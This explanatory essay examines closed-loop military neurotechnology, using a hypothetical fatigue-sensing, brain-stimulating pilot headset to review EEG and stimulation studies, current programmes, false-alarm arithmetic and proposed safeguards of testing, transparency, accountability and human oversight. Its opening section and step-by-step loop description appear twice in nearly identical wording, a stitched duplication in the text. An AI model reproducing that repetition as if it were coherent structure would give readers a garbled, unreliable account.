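# Safeguards for military neurotechnology: testing, transparency, accountability and human oversight

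## How an algorithm could adjust a soldier's thinking

Neurotechnology means devices that record, interpret or change activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system. Its main users are doctors, who implant such devices to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, for instance. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives two reasons for armed forces' interest in the technology. It could treat wounded soldiers, and it could be used for enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's performance.

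Some of these devices only sense brain activity. Others stimulate the brain, changing its activity with electric current, magnetic fields or ultrasound, either from outside the skull or through an implant. A brain-computer interface (BCI) carries signals between the brain and a computer, in one direction or both. If a device can both sense and stimulate, engineers can add an algorithm that uses the measured brain activity to infer a state such as fatigue, then adjusts the stimulation without waiting for a person. Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open loop, someone sets the stimulation beforehand and the device does not adjust it.

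A hypothetical closed-loop flight helmet could use sensors to detect fatigue in a pilot's brain activity and electrodes to respond with mild electrical stimulation. Nobody sells such a helmet, and no armed force has publicly reported using a closed-loop device on healthy soldiers in operations. But laboratories have built most of the parts, so it makes sense to ask now what safeguards should be in place before an algorithm adjusts a pilot's brain in flight.

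### The loop, step by step

In the pilot's headset, the loop would run like this:

1. Record. Sensors on the scalp pick up the faint voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce. This is electroencephalography, or EEG.
2. Clean the signal. Blinks, neck muscles and the movement of the aircraft also disturb the recording, and software has to remove what they add.
3. Infer a state. An algorithm compares the cleaned signal with patterns from rested and tired people and estimates how tired this pilot is.
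4. Decide. The algorithm chooses whether to stimulate, where and how strongly. Designers can set operating limits, which are bounds on strength, place, duration and circumstances that the algorithm cannot exceed.
5. Stimulate. Electrodes pass a weak current through the scalp. Most military studies of electrical stimulation use a steady current, a method known as transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS).
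6. Measure again. The sensors record what happened, and the loop starts over.

Recording EEG is harder in an aircraft than in a laboratory. *Evaluation of a Commercial EEG System Beneath the Aviator's Helmet* (Feltman, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Three helicopter pilots wore a 20-channel sensor strip, and each flew two one-hour sessions in a Black Hawk simulator with a different helmet liner each time. The signal was usable, but the helmets hurt, and the paper advises against wearing the set-up for more than 30 minutes in research studies. A fatigue detector with that limit would be of little help on the long missions where fatigue sets in. The paper also found no published study that had successfully recorded EEG during helicopter flight.

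There has been some progress in fixed-wing aircraft. In *WANDA Wireless Anatomical Neuro-physiological Device for Aircrew*, Lasser, Rios and colleagues built ten dry sensors into a standard military flight helmet and tested it in a six-seat civilian propeller plane. They detected a known brain response to a flickering light, a rhythm at 12 cycles per second. Large disturbances obscured the signal during acceleration, take-off, climb, turns and landing, although software recovered part of it. So the first two steps of the loop can work in gentle flight. The team did not test whether the helmet could recognise fatigue.

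That third step, inferring a state, is where I would expect most of the trouble.

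## How an algorithm could adjust a soldier's thinking

Neurotechnology consists of devices that record, interpret or change activity in the brain or the rest of the nervous system. Its main users are doctors, who implant such devices to treat conditions such as epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain* (Mantellassi and Madziwa, 2025), a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), gives two reasons for armed forces' interest: treating wounded soldiers, and enhancement, which means raising a healthy person's performance.

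Some of these devices only sense brain activity. Others stimulate the brain, changing its activity with electric current, magnetic fields or ultrasound, from outside the skull or through an implant. A brain-computer interface (BCI) carries signals between the brain and a computer, in one direction or both. In a device that both senses and stimulates, an algorithm can use the measured brain activity to infer a state such as fatigue, then adjust the stimulation without waiting for a person. Engineers call this a closed loop. In an open loop, the stimulation runs as someone set it beforehand.

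The pilot's headset, an invented example, is a flight helmet with sensors that detect fatigue in the pilot's brain activity and electrodes that respond with mild electrical stimulation. No armed force has publicly reported using a closed-loop device like this on healthy soldiers in operations. But laboratories have built most of the parts, so it makes sense to ask now what safeguards should be in place before an algorithm adjusts a pilot's brain activity in flight.

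### The loop, step by step

In the pilot's headset, the loop would run like this:

1. Record. Sensors on the scalp pick up the faint voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce. This is electroencephalography, or EEG.
2. Clean the signal. Blinks, muscles and the movement of the aircraft also disturb the recording, and software has to remove what they add.
3. Infer a state. An algorithm compares the cleaned signal with patterns from rested and tired people and estimates how tired this pilot is.
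4. Decide. The algorithm chooses whether to stimulate, where and how strongly. Designers can set operating limits, which are bounds on strength, place, duration and circumstances that the algorithm cannot exceed.
5. Stimulate. Electrodes pass a weak current through the scalp. The usual method is a steady current, known as transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS).
6. Measure again. The sensors record what happened, and the loop starts over.

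Recording EEG is harder in an aircraft than in a laboratory. In *Evaluation of a Commercial EEG System Beneath the Aviator's Helmet*, Feltman, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory fitted three helicopter pilots with a 20-channel sensor strip. Each pilot flew two one-hour sessions in a Black Hawk simulator, with a different helmet liner each time. The signal was usable, but the helmets became so uncomfortable that the team advises against research sessions of more than 30 minutes. A fatigue detector with that limit would be of little help on the long missions where fatigue sets in. The team also found no published study reporting successful EEG recording during helicopter flight.

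Research in fixed-wing aircraft is a little further along. In *WANDA Wireless Anatomical Neuro-physiological Device for Aircrew*, Lasser, Rios and colleagues built ten dry sensors into a standard military flight helmet and tested it in a six-seat civilian propeller plane. They detected the brain's known response to a flickering light, here a rhythm of 12 cycles per second. Large disturbances covered the recording during acceleration, take-off and climb, and again in turns and on landing, although software recovered part of the signal. So the first two steps can work in gentle flight, but the team did not test whether the helmet could recognise fatigue.

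The International Civil Aviation Organization defines fatigue as a state of reduced mental or physical capability caused by lost sleep, long waking hours, the body clock or workload, as cited in *The evaluation of cEEGrids for fatigue detection in aviation*. Fatigue cannot be measured directly, so an algorithm has to estimate it from brain rhythms. Hamann and Carstengerdes (2023), in *Assessing the development of mental fatigue during simulated flights*, recorded 31 people during a 90-minute simulated flight task. Alpha rhythms rose early over the back of the head and then levelled off, while theta rhythms rose slowly and steadily at the front. The participants felt more and more tired, but their performance held steady. A headset that relied on these rhythms might therefore start stimulating a pilot who was still flying well. That could be a useful early warning or an unnecessary intervention,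 and EEG alone cannot show which.

The loop also has to be fast enough. According to *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation* (2025), a closed loop may do no better than an open one if its delay is longer than the time over which brain activity can be predicted. That work concerns rapid neural activity, whereas fatigue builds up over minutes or hours, so delay is probably less of a problem for the pilot's headset than a wrong inference.

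All six steps have run together in a laboratory. *Closed-Loop Transcranial Electrical Neurostimulation for Sustained Attention Enhancement* describes a system that adjusted the location and strength of the current in real time while a small number of volunteers took an attention test.

### Monitoring, advising and adjusting

These devices fall into three levels. A monitoring device only collects information, perhaps for a flight surgeon to read after landing. An advisory device warns someone, who then decides what to do. An adjusting device changes the brain itself.

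Suppose the pilot's headset wrongly classifies her as exhausted. If the headset only gives advice, it sounds a tone, and she can ignore the warning if she feels alert. A headset that adjusts her thinking would instead start a current that acts on the brain she would use to notice the mistake. Evidence that a monitor is safe and accurate enough to give advice therefore does not show that a device is safe and accurate enough to stimulate the brain.

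A closed-loop system also does not have to act directly on the brain. Mantellassi and Madziwa list rest and a change of task alongside stimulation as possible responses when a soldier's focus drops. In *Army successfully tests in-flight life-saving system for incapacitated pilots*, the U.S. Army reported a flight test that linked a helicopter pilot's vital signs to the aircraft's autonomous flight system. The news site ECOticias reported in *A European country is already analyzing the brain waves* (2026) that software in the Netherlands reads military pilots' EEG in a simulator and changes the difficulty of the mission as they fly. Both approaches respond to the pilot's condition without stimulating the brain. Anyone who proposes stimulation should explain why these approaches would not be enough.

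### Where the programmes stand

The tools armed forces already use widely are much simpler. Wentling (2026), in *97% of US soldiers complete brain health assessment*, reported on periodic cognitive tests that let medical staff track changes over a soldier's career. These tests do not monitor the brain continuously.

*AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) describes the best-documented monitoring project, a $1.2 million US Air Force project with Neurable, a start-up that sells $500 headphones with EEG sensors in the fabric. In the consumer version, an app suggests a break when an algorithm trained to detect the brainwaves that accompany slow and inaccurate work finds similar ones. The military study will compare brainwaves with performance under different conditions, such as memory with and without sleep deprivation. Neurable's co-founder, Adam Molnar, expects to finish development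 within two years and plans to use other headgear, such as helmets or noise protectors. The alerts are meant to teach service members to change their own behaviour and brainwaves. The device raises privacy worries, but it monitors and advises without stimulating the brain.

Aptima, a US engineering company, is developing a helmet system for Army helicopter pilots. Aptima's *'CrewCare-HHS' to deliver unobtrusive multimodal sensors and advanced analytics* (2025) describes optical and motion sensors on the forehead that track vital signs and mental workload, check for early signs of oxygen shortage and produce alerts. The system has no EEG and does not stimulate the brain, though commentators sometimes mention it alongside brain stimulation. Aptima has separately proposed an EEG system inside a flight helmet, according to the contract database Inknowvation. Aptima (2025) also announced a Defense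 Health Agency contract for another optical monitor, which estimates whether aircrew are ready to fly.

The closest real project to the pilot's headset is probably one to monitor aircrew fatigue, funded by an Air Force small-business award of about $1.5 million, also listed by Inknowvation. The project summary describes tDCS and stimulation of the vagus nerve, which runs from the brain to the chest and abdomen, as proven countermeasures. It is unclear whether the contractor intends to combine the monitor and stimulator in one automatic device. According to the summary, the Defense Department does not currently require physiological monitoring of aircrew for fatigue.

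Research on stimulation itself goes back much further. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, funded closed-loop work on memory and mental health, and in 2017 it began a programme on vagus-nerve stimulation to speed up training. The Air Force Research Laboratory also announced a closed-loop system for training pilots, which Airforce Technology reported would combine brain recording with non-invasive stimulation. But decades of experiments had not led to battlefield use, Łukasz Kamieński, a professor of security studies at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, wrote in *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front* (February 2026). An older item in Air & Space Forces Magazine had cited a laboratory engineer's view that stimulation for drone operators was "well beyond the proof-of-concept phase". Kamieński was arguing for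 faster development, so he had no reason to play down what exists.

China's work is harder to assess. The most recent public evidence is *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026), a November report in the state-run Global Times on an aerospace medicine meeting in Xi'an. Yang Liu of the Air Force Medical University said at the meeting that brief electrical stimulation between or after missions can relieve pilots' mental fatigue. Another exhibit tracked pilots' eye movements and physiology to score their attention in training. The article gives no trial results or number of pilots, and it does not describe a device that combines the two functions or stimulates anyone in flight. Kamieński also mentions a Chinese "military brain project" and research at the National University of Defense Technology, but thinks these programmes have probably not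 reached deployment. On the civilian side, *Clinical Translation of Brain-Computer Interface in China* (2026) counts 23 closed-loop trials, 16 of them for stroke, among 134 in the country's clinical trial registry.

NATO has adopted a strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement, but that does not mean a device has been fielded. Several allied governments do study the methods. Van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, who reviewed electrical stimulation for military use, include scientists from British, US and Australian defence laboratories.

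UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025*, a summary of the institute's November 2025 conference, is consistent with this account. It describes military neurotechnology as early and mostly exploratory. The most likely near-term uses are medical rehabilitation, recruitment and training, because they take place in secure and controlled settings. Special operations forces would probably be the first to use it in operations. These conclusions are the judgement of invited experts rather than the result of a survey of programmes. Nothing in the public record so far contradicts them, though secret work could.

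### The case for the devices

The military argument starts from the fact that tired people make mistakes. Civilian flying gives an idea of how common fatigue is. *Three-quarters of European pilots report cockpit microsleeps, survey finds* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes a survey of 7,200 airline pilots in 32 countries, in which 76% said they had briefly and involuntarily fallen asleep on duty in the previous month. More than half admitted to having flown when too exhausted to do so safely, and only one in three routinely reported being too tired to fly. Pilots who answer such a survey may be more tired than those who don't, but a system that relies on pilots to report their own fatigue will still miss many of them.

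The other half of the argument is that soldiers are overloaded. Mantellassi and Madziwa describe soldiers who must follow more and more data streams and work with machines that act faster than people do. Better alertness and attention might help them keep up.

Kamieński also compares brain stimulation with drugs. US forces have used amphetamines since the Second World War, and some aircrews still have access to "go-pills", although modafinil replaced dextroamphetamine in 2017. An electric current aimed at one region of the brain might be safer and more precise than a drug that acts on the whole brain. If commanders already accept the pills, he argues, they need not treat stimulation as more controversial.

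Kamieński concedes that the studies of how well stimulation works are small, inconsistent and mostly confined to laboratories. He would begin with training, recovery and desk work such as image analysis, and leave combat for later. He also wants stimulation compared with other methods. In October, Myers (2026) reported in *Army pilots are trying virtual reality to stay more alert in flight* that the US Army's 101st Combat Aviation Brigade is trying out one such method, a virtual-reality attention trainer.

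### Kamieński's warning

In a second essay from 2026, *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, Kamieński cautions that a closed loop may weaken the human agency it is meant to strengthen. People who drink coffee can usually feel its effects. He writes that a closed loop works below that level of awareness, so soldiers may not know what the algorithm inferred or how it changed their state of mind. He compares it to autocorrect, which fixes typing errors but sometimes changes the meaning before the writer notices.

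He grants that such a device cannot implant goals, so a soldier's actions remain intentional, but the soldier loses some understanding and control. A pilot may consent to using the headset without knowing what it is doing to her at a given moment. She may also stop feeling that her decisions are her own, as some patients with brain implants have reported. If the device misreads her and something goes wrong, responsibility could be spread among the pilot, her commander, the manufacturer and the algorithm.

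Kamieński also suggests that AI might pull human reasoning towards whatever is statistically likely. His evidence is a study in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80% of the time. This argument is less convincing for a fatigue headset, which gives no advice and is only meant to keep the pilot awake.

The argument about awareness is stronger, but it needs two qualifications. First, fatigue also affects a pilot's thinking without her noticing, and a pilot who falls asleep has no agency to protect, so the fair comparison is between a pilot using the device and a tired pilot without it, not an ideal one. Second, some of the secrecy is a design choice. A headset could sound a tone whenever it stimulates the brain and display what it inferred. The pilot would then know when the device was acting, though she still could not feel which of her judgements it had affected.

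### Four safeguards

Kamieński ends by calling for testing, transparency, accountability and meaningful human oversight. He does not define these terms, and each can mean very little without a definition.

Testing means gathering evidence, before use, that the device reads the wearer's state correctly, that its stimulation improves performance on the real task, and that it does no unacceptable harm. The evidence has to come from the kinds of people and conditions the device is meant for. A trial with rested students at a desk is weak evidence of how the device will work for a pilot on her third night flight. An adaptive algorithm, unlike a locked one, keeps changing with new data during use, so a single round of tests before approval cannot cover it.

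Transparency requires giving different information to wearers, overseers and the public. Wearers should know when the device is stimulating, what it inferred and what the known risks are. Overseers, such as flight surgeons, safety investigators and independent reviewers, need test results, operating limits and the device's logs. The public needs to know that the programme exists, what it is for, which rules apply and how often it has caused harm, even if technical details stay secret.

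Accountability means that identifiable people and institutions answer for the decision to use the device, for its settings and for its failures. It requires records good enough to reconstruct what happened, and a way for anyone harmed, including the wearer, to obtain a remedy.

Human oversight is the ability of identified people to understand, limit, stop and review what the device does. For the pilot's headset, this might include an off switch within the pilot's reach, limits that a doctor sets before the flight, and a review of the logs afterwards. Meaningful human control, a related standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, instead concerns decisions to use force.

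### How a soldier differs from a patient

Medicine already has versions of all four safeguards, but soldiers differ from patients in ways that make them difficult to copy.

The soldier is healthy, unlike someone with severe epilepsy, who can weigh an implant's side effects against seizures. A tired pilot only needs sleep, so she has less to gain from taking a risk and more harmless alternatives.

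The pilot is also under orders. A patient can refuse treatment or find another doctor, but a pilot who declines the headset may wonder how refusing will affect her career. James Giordano of the US National Defense University, speaking for himself, told Sternstein that service members must be able to opt in or out without penalty.

When a medical device malfunctions, it usually harms the patient, but a soldier wearing the headset may be armed, so a malfunction might harm people on the ground. The speakers at UNIDIR's conference asked how a court should assess a soldier's intent, or her duty to disobey a plainly unlawful order, if a device has induced her impulses.

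A civilian doctor can look up an implant, read the published trials and call the manufacturer. A military doctor may be unable to do any of this if the device is classified. In an example from UNIDIR, a captured soldier's device fails and the other side's doctors may be unable to diagnose or treat the fault.

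## Laboratory evidence on brain monitoring and stimulation

The best evidence that a closed loop can change how people think comes from patients with severe epilepsy. Surgeons implant electrodes in their brains to find where the seizures start, and some patients agree to take memory or attention tests while the electrodes are in place. Researchers can record from inside the skull, where the signal is much clearer than on the scalp, and stimulate the brain directly. However, these patients are poor stand-ins for healthy pilots, and doctors place the electrodes for medical reasons rather than to suit the experiment.

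### Implants that help memory and implants that harm it

DARPA funded two of the best-known experiments. In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) tested 25 patients. Each patient studied lists of 12 nouns, did arithmetic as a distraction, then recalled as many words as possible. Over at least three sessions without stimulation, the team trained a separate algorithm for each patient to distinguish brain activity that preceded remembering from activity that preceded forgetting. In later sessions, the algorithm estimated, as each word appeared, how likely the patient was to recall it. If the estimate fell below 50%, the system stimulated the brain for half a second.

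The team compared these lists with lists the same patients were given without stimulation. Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised the odds of recalling a word by a factor of 1.18, which the team also reported as a 15% relative gain. These patients normally remembered about 26% of the words, so a 15% gain across a whole list would add about half a word out of 12. Recall did not reliably change in patients stimulated elsewhere in the brain.

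Hampson, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, instead modelled how cells in a patient's hippocampus, a region that helps form new memories, fired when the patient remembered something correctly. They then used the stimulator to play a similar pattern back. Wake Forest Baptist Medical Center's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018) describes two tests. In the first, eight patients saw an image and, after a short delay, picked it out of four or five. Stimulation improved their scores by 37% over baseline. In the second, they had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier, and stimulation improved their scores by 35%. These effects are much larger than the 15% above, but with only eight patients, their true size could be very different.

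One study found that stimulating the entorhinal region made spatial memory more accurate, but stimulation there can also impair memory. In the later *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (2016), Jacobs and colleagues applied current at 50 pulses per second to the hippocampus and the neighbouring entorhinal region while patients were learning. The patients' memory for both places and words got worse.

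Timing may explain part of the disagreement. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a meeting on deep brain stimulation, covers work in which stimulation improved recall when the brain was in a poor state for learning but worsened it when the state was good. *Why does invasive brain stimulation sometimes improve memory and sometimes impair it?* cites another study in which stimulation between learning and recall impaired memory more than stimulation during either stage. The pattern of the current probably also matters, since Hampson's team and Jacobs's team both stimulated the hippocampus and got opposite results.

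### What later studies repeated

Some of the best evidence on the timing of stimulation came from a technical error in a study of 47 patients, 14 of whom had data in the 2018 paper (Ezzyat, Kragel and colleagues, 2023, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*). For 13 of the 47, the error scrambled the labels in the training data, so the algorithm learned nothing and triggered stimulation at effectively random moments. Memory did not improve in those 13, but it did in the other 34, specifically where the stimulated spot lay near white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions.

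Zhang, Ezzyat and colleagues (2026), in *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, analysed 61 sessions from 50 patients, probably including many of the same people. Closed-loop stimulation raised recall by 12.4% on average, while stimulation at random times changed it by less than 1%. The difference is about twice its standard error, so the evidence that closed-loop timing helps is decent but not overwhelming. Timing still mattered in a statistical model that also accounted for each patient's memory and the location of the electrodes.

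Around this average, gains varied with how good patients' memory was at the start, which is important for military use. Patients who started with poor memory gained 21.5%, while those who started with better memory gained 2.8%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and some patients got worse. Part of this pattern could be an artefact, because someone who happens to do badly on the unstimulated lists will seem to improve on the stimulated ones even if stimulation has no effect. But the patients stimulated at random times did not show the pattern, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it.

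Hampson's group got similar results with a simpler method. Roeder, She and colleagues (2024), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, gave 14 patients fixed stimulation patterns, one for each of five kinds of image, such as animals or tools. Performance changed significantly in 22.4% of the combinations of patient and image type, with almost two improvements for every decline. Nearly all the improvements were in patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain. The seven patients with intact memory gained little.

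Researchers have also tested the closed-loop word-list method in people with brain injuries, a group important to military medicine. The review *Traumatic Brain Injury and Neuromodulation Techniques in Rehabilitation* reports that Kahana and colleagues improved these patients' recall by 19% with this method.

The closed-loop memory effect has been replicated, at least by the research groups that discovered it. It looks like a treatment for people with poor memory. None of these studies gives much reason to expect a benefit in someone who has passed the selection tests for pilot training.

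### Faster reactions are not always better

Attention is more relevant than memory to the purpose of the pilot's headset. In *Closed-loop enhancement and neural decoding of cognitive control in humans*, Basu, Yousefi and colleagues studied cognitive control, the ability to hold back an automatic response in favour of a better one. Their 21 epilepsy patients saw three digits and pressed the key for the one that differed from the other two. On hard trials, that digit's position on the screen suggested the wrong key, and the patients took 216 milliseconds longer to answer than on easy trials.

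Six patients received brief stimulation on a random half of the trials in some blocks. The stimulation targeted the internal capsule, a bundle of fibres that links the front of the brain with deeper structures. Patients reacted faster with stimulation and made no more mistakes than without it. The effect on speed was consistent but small, with stimulation accounting for roughly half a percent of the variation in reaction times. All the patients were already more than 95% accurate, so the test was not well suited to detecting a change in accuracy.

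Only three patients tried the closed-loop version. A computer estimated each patient's underlying reaction time and triggered stimulation when the estimate rose above a threshold, so this loop responded to key presses rather than brain activity. The team showed separately that brain recordings could provide a similar estimate. At the most effective sites, reaction times improved more than with random stimulation, but the closed loop also stimulated more often, and the gain per pulse was not reliably higher.

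However, as the three patients became faster overall, their extra delay on hard trials grew. Random stimulation had reduced both overall response time and this delay, so the trade-off may not be inevitable. Still, the system improved the quantity it was controlling while a related one got worse, a common problem when engineers optimise a single number. A headset that used reaction time to measure alertness could do the same without anyone noticing. The patients could not tell when the stimulation was on.

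The basic effect has been fairly robust. Basu's team tried to replicate a finding from *Deep brain stimulation of the internal capsule enhances human cognitive control* (Widge, Zorowitz and colleagues, 2019) and got nearly identical results in a different group of patients. *Striatal stimulation enhances cognitive control and evidence processing in rodents and humans* (2024) extended the work to rodents and found signs of the same mechanism in the earlier human data. The closed-loop result, however, comes from three people, each tested in one session. Basu and colleagues want careful ethical consultation before anyone uses the method outside strictly controlled research, because it worked in patients with no obvious cognitive impairment and might tempt people to try it for enhancement.

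Studies of Parkinson's patients show why speed alone is a bad measure. Doctors treat the disease by stimulating the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps people hold back hasty actions. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions* reviews three studies that examined patients' quickest responses when two answers competed. Stimulation significantly increased errors among these responses in two of the studies, and the third found a change in the same direction.

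The effects of stimulation can also depend on its frequency and location. In *20 Hz beta stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus improves response inhibition*, patients reacted 77 milliseconds more slowly under low-frequency stimulation than under the usual high-frequency stimulation, but their error rate was 3.7 percentage points lower. Judged by reaction time alone, the high-frequency setting would have looked better despite producing more errors. *Stimulation of non-motor subthalamic nucleus impairs selective response inhibition via prefrontal connectivity* tested 14 patients on a task in which they had to look away from a target. They failed more often the more the current spread into a part of the nucleus that does not control movement.

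### Current through the scalp

A pilot's headset would stimulate the brain from outside the skull, so the current would be weaker and more spread out when it reached the brain. *Transcutaneous and transcranial electrical stimulation for enhancing military performance* (van der Groen, Rafique and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 experiments published between 2019 and 2024, with about 570 participants, of whom at most about 500 were military personnel. Eight experiments used a steady current (tDCS), one used an alternating current, and two stimulated the vagus nerve through the ear or neck. All compared real stimulation with a sham, in which participants wear the electrodes but get little or no current. The table lists the experiments by size.

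| People enrolled | Stimulation | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|
| 98 Australian soldiers | Steady current, right frontal or visual areas | None on spotting threats |
| 74 military and civilian | Steady current, right parietal area | None on visual search training |
| 74 service members | Steady current, right prefrontal area | None overall on working memory or startle |
| 60 members of a military medical university | Vagus nerve, ear | Better on two tests of restraint when combined with training; none on a third test |
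| 60 undergraduates | Alternating current, left prefrontal area | Better on one test of mental control; none on another |
| 51 US Air Force personnel | Steady current, left prefrontal area | Not reported; brain connectivity changed |
| 47 recruits from a US air base | Steady current, left prefrontal area | Not reported; blood flow in the brain changed |
| 42 US Air Force personnel | Vagus nerve, neck | Better multitasking and one vigilance test; none on another vigilance test or working memory |
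| 29 from China's Air Force Medical University | Steady current, left prefrontal area | None; brain responses changed |
| 20 active-duty personnel | Steady current, left prefrontal area | Better multitasking |
| 12 Iranian military aviators | Steady current, both prefrontal areas | Better visual search and attention |

The three largest experiments found no overall benefit, and the two clearest successes came from the smallest. Van der Groen and colleagues judged the study of Iranian aviators to be at high risk of bias. The multitasking study analysed only eight people per group. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups requires about 16/*d*² people in each. Eight per group is enough only for a very large effect of about 1.4 standard deviations. Detecting a modest effect of 0.3 would require nearly 180 per group, and no group in these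 experiments reached 40. The small studies' successes could therefore be due to chance, and the larger studies could have missed a modest benefit.

The reviewers found mixed results overall and no reliable effect on vigilance. This weakens the case for the pilot's headset, since tired pilots lose vigilance. An earlier review of tDCS in healthy adults of military age found more favorable results, with some benefit in 26 of 34 articles, but most of that work used abstract laboratory tasks. Soldiers may also have less room to improve because they have already trained for the job.

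The most encouraging result for fatigue came from the neck stimulation study. People who received the stimulation felt less tired and more energetic than those who received the sham, and did better on a test of sustained attention. They did no better on the Mackworth Clock Test, in which people watch a pointer move round a dial and report rare jumps. The study analysed data from 40 people after a single session, and researchers would need to repeat it before building a device based on it.

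Magnetic stimulation has had disappointing results too. In *Prolonged intermittent theta burst stimulation targeting the left prefrontal cortex and cerebellum*, healthy people did no better on tests of working memory and mental control with real stimulation than with a sham. The measured differences were at most about a sixth of a standard deviation.

Nearly all of this evidence is open-loop. The closed-loop attention system described earlier involved only a few volunteers, and systems that adjust scalp stimulation to improve attention are still under development, according to the review *Closed-loop neuromodulation*. Better timing might improve a method that has little effect on average, as it seems to have done for memory implants, but this is only a hope and depends on detecting the right moment.

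Scalp stimulation often causes itching or tingling and rarely anything worse, but safety data from the military experiments are limited. Eight of the 11 experiments did not report side effects at all. In the other three, about 110 people received real stimulation, and one had a skin lesion that healed within a week. Even if nobody in a group that size suffers a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could be as high as about 1 in 37.

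Long-term use of brain stimulation is mostly unstudied. None of the military experiments stimulated anyone more than three times. Trials in patients with depression have run for up to 21 sessions and found more skin redness and heat but no general rise in side effects. Some people who buy devices for home use give themselves more than 100 sessions, and nobody has followed them carefully. A pilot who wore a stimulation headset on every long flight could exceed 100 sessions in a year or two.

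### Can an algorithm recognise the right moment?

A detector usually scores best when researchers test it on data from the same people and the same day as its training data. Brain signals differ between people and change from day to day as sensors shift and the wearer's sleep, mood or caffeine intake varies. The pilot's headset would have to work on new days, with new pilots and in a vibrating aircraft. The helmet recordings described earlier did not show that an algorithm can recognise fatigue in those conditions.

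The memory implants give some idea of how hard the problem is. Researchers often measure a detector's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the algorithm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen remembered word than to a randomly chosen forgotten one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. Ezzyat and colleagues trained each algorithm on recordings from electrodes inside the skull of the patient who would use it. In later sessions the average AUC was 0.61, which is reliably but only slightly better than guessing. If the scores for remembered and forgotten words follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUC can be right about 58% of the time for both kinds of word. Under the same assumption, being right 90% of the time would require an AUC of about 0.97.

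Fatigue may be easier to detect than a momentary lapse of memory because it builds up slowly, which lets an algorithm average several minutes of data. Whether someone recalls a word also depends on more than the state of the brain when the word appeared, so 0.61 probably understates how well the algorithm read that state. But the headset would have to pick up signals through skull and hair, inside a moving helmet.

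The meaning of some signals is also unclear. Hamann and Carstengerdes found that theta rhythms at the front of the head rose as people grew tired. Yet *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes attention devices meant to amplify frontal theta, because the rhythm also accompanies concentration. If a headset detects more theta, the pilot might be tired or working hard. Basu and colleagues found that theta rose reliably when they averaged over many trials, but their algorithms made little use of it to track performance from one trial to the next. A signal that is reliable on average can therefore be no use for deciding whether to stimulate someone at a given moment.

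### Why most alarms could be false

Even when a detector is good, many of its alarms are false if the condition it looks for is rare. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 pilots wear the headset, 50 of them are dangerously tired, and the detector is right for 90% of the tired pilots and 90% of the fit ones.

- Of the 50 tired pilots, it flags 45 and misses 5.
- Of the 950 fit pilots, it correctly clears 855 and flags 95.

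The headset raises 140 alarms, and 95 of them are false. About two alarms in three therefore concern a pilot who is fine, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. In general, if a share *p* of pilots is tired, the detector catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the fit ones, then the share of alarms that are correct is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

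Here that is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%.

The share of false alarms depends heavily on how many of the wearers are tired. On a long night mission where 300 of the 1,000 pilots are tired, the same detector would raise 270 correct alarms and 70 false ones, so about one in five alarms would be false. This is a good reason to restrict a fatigue headset to flights where fatigue is likely. A headset with the memory implants' AUC of 0.61 would perform much worse. Among the original 1,000 pilots, it would flag about 29 tired pilots and 400 fit ones.

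Those figures are for a single check, but a closed loop checks repeatedly. If the headset tests a fit pilot every ten minutes for three hours, with an independent 10% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Real errors would not be independent. A pilot with unusual brain rhythms would probably trigger the alarm on every flight while others never did, so a few people would receive the unnecessary stimulation.

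In a closed loop, each false alarm triggers stimulation that the brain didn't need. The memory research suggests that this could be harmless or could make performance worse. Random stimulation had no effect on average in Zhang's study, but the think-tank proceedings report reduced recall when stimulation was given during a good state. Nobody knows which result applies to a rested pilot. Designers could reduce false alarms by making the detector stricter, but it would then miss more pilots who are about to fall asleep.

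### What a test before fielding must measure

These experiments point to a fairly specific list of requirements for any closed-loop device that an armed force wants to use on healthy personnel.

1. The trial needs a convincing sham. Even people with a sham on their scalp feel things: in an early review of tDCS, about 39% of people reported itching with real current and 33% with the sham. Another group should receive the same amount of real stimulation at random times. Without that group, nobody can tell whether the algorithm contributes anything, as the labelling error in the 2023 memory study showed by accident.

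2. Testers should measure the detector separately from the stimulator, on pilots, days and aircraft that played no part in its training. They should report missed cases and false alarms for tired and rested pilots, along with how common fatigue was in the test. A single accuracy figure is not enough.

3. The outcome has to include judgement and restraint as well as speed. In a simulator, that could mean how often pilots abort a bad landing, question a wrong instruction or hold fire when a target turns out to be civilian.

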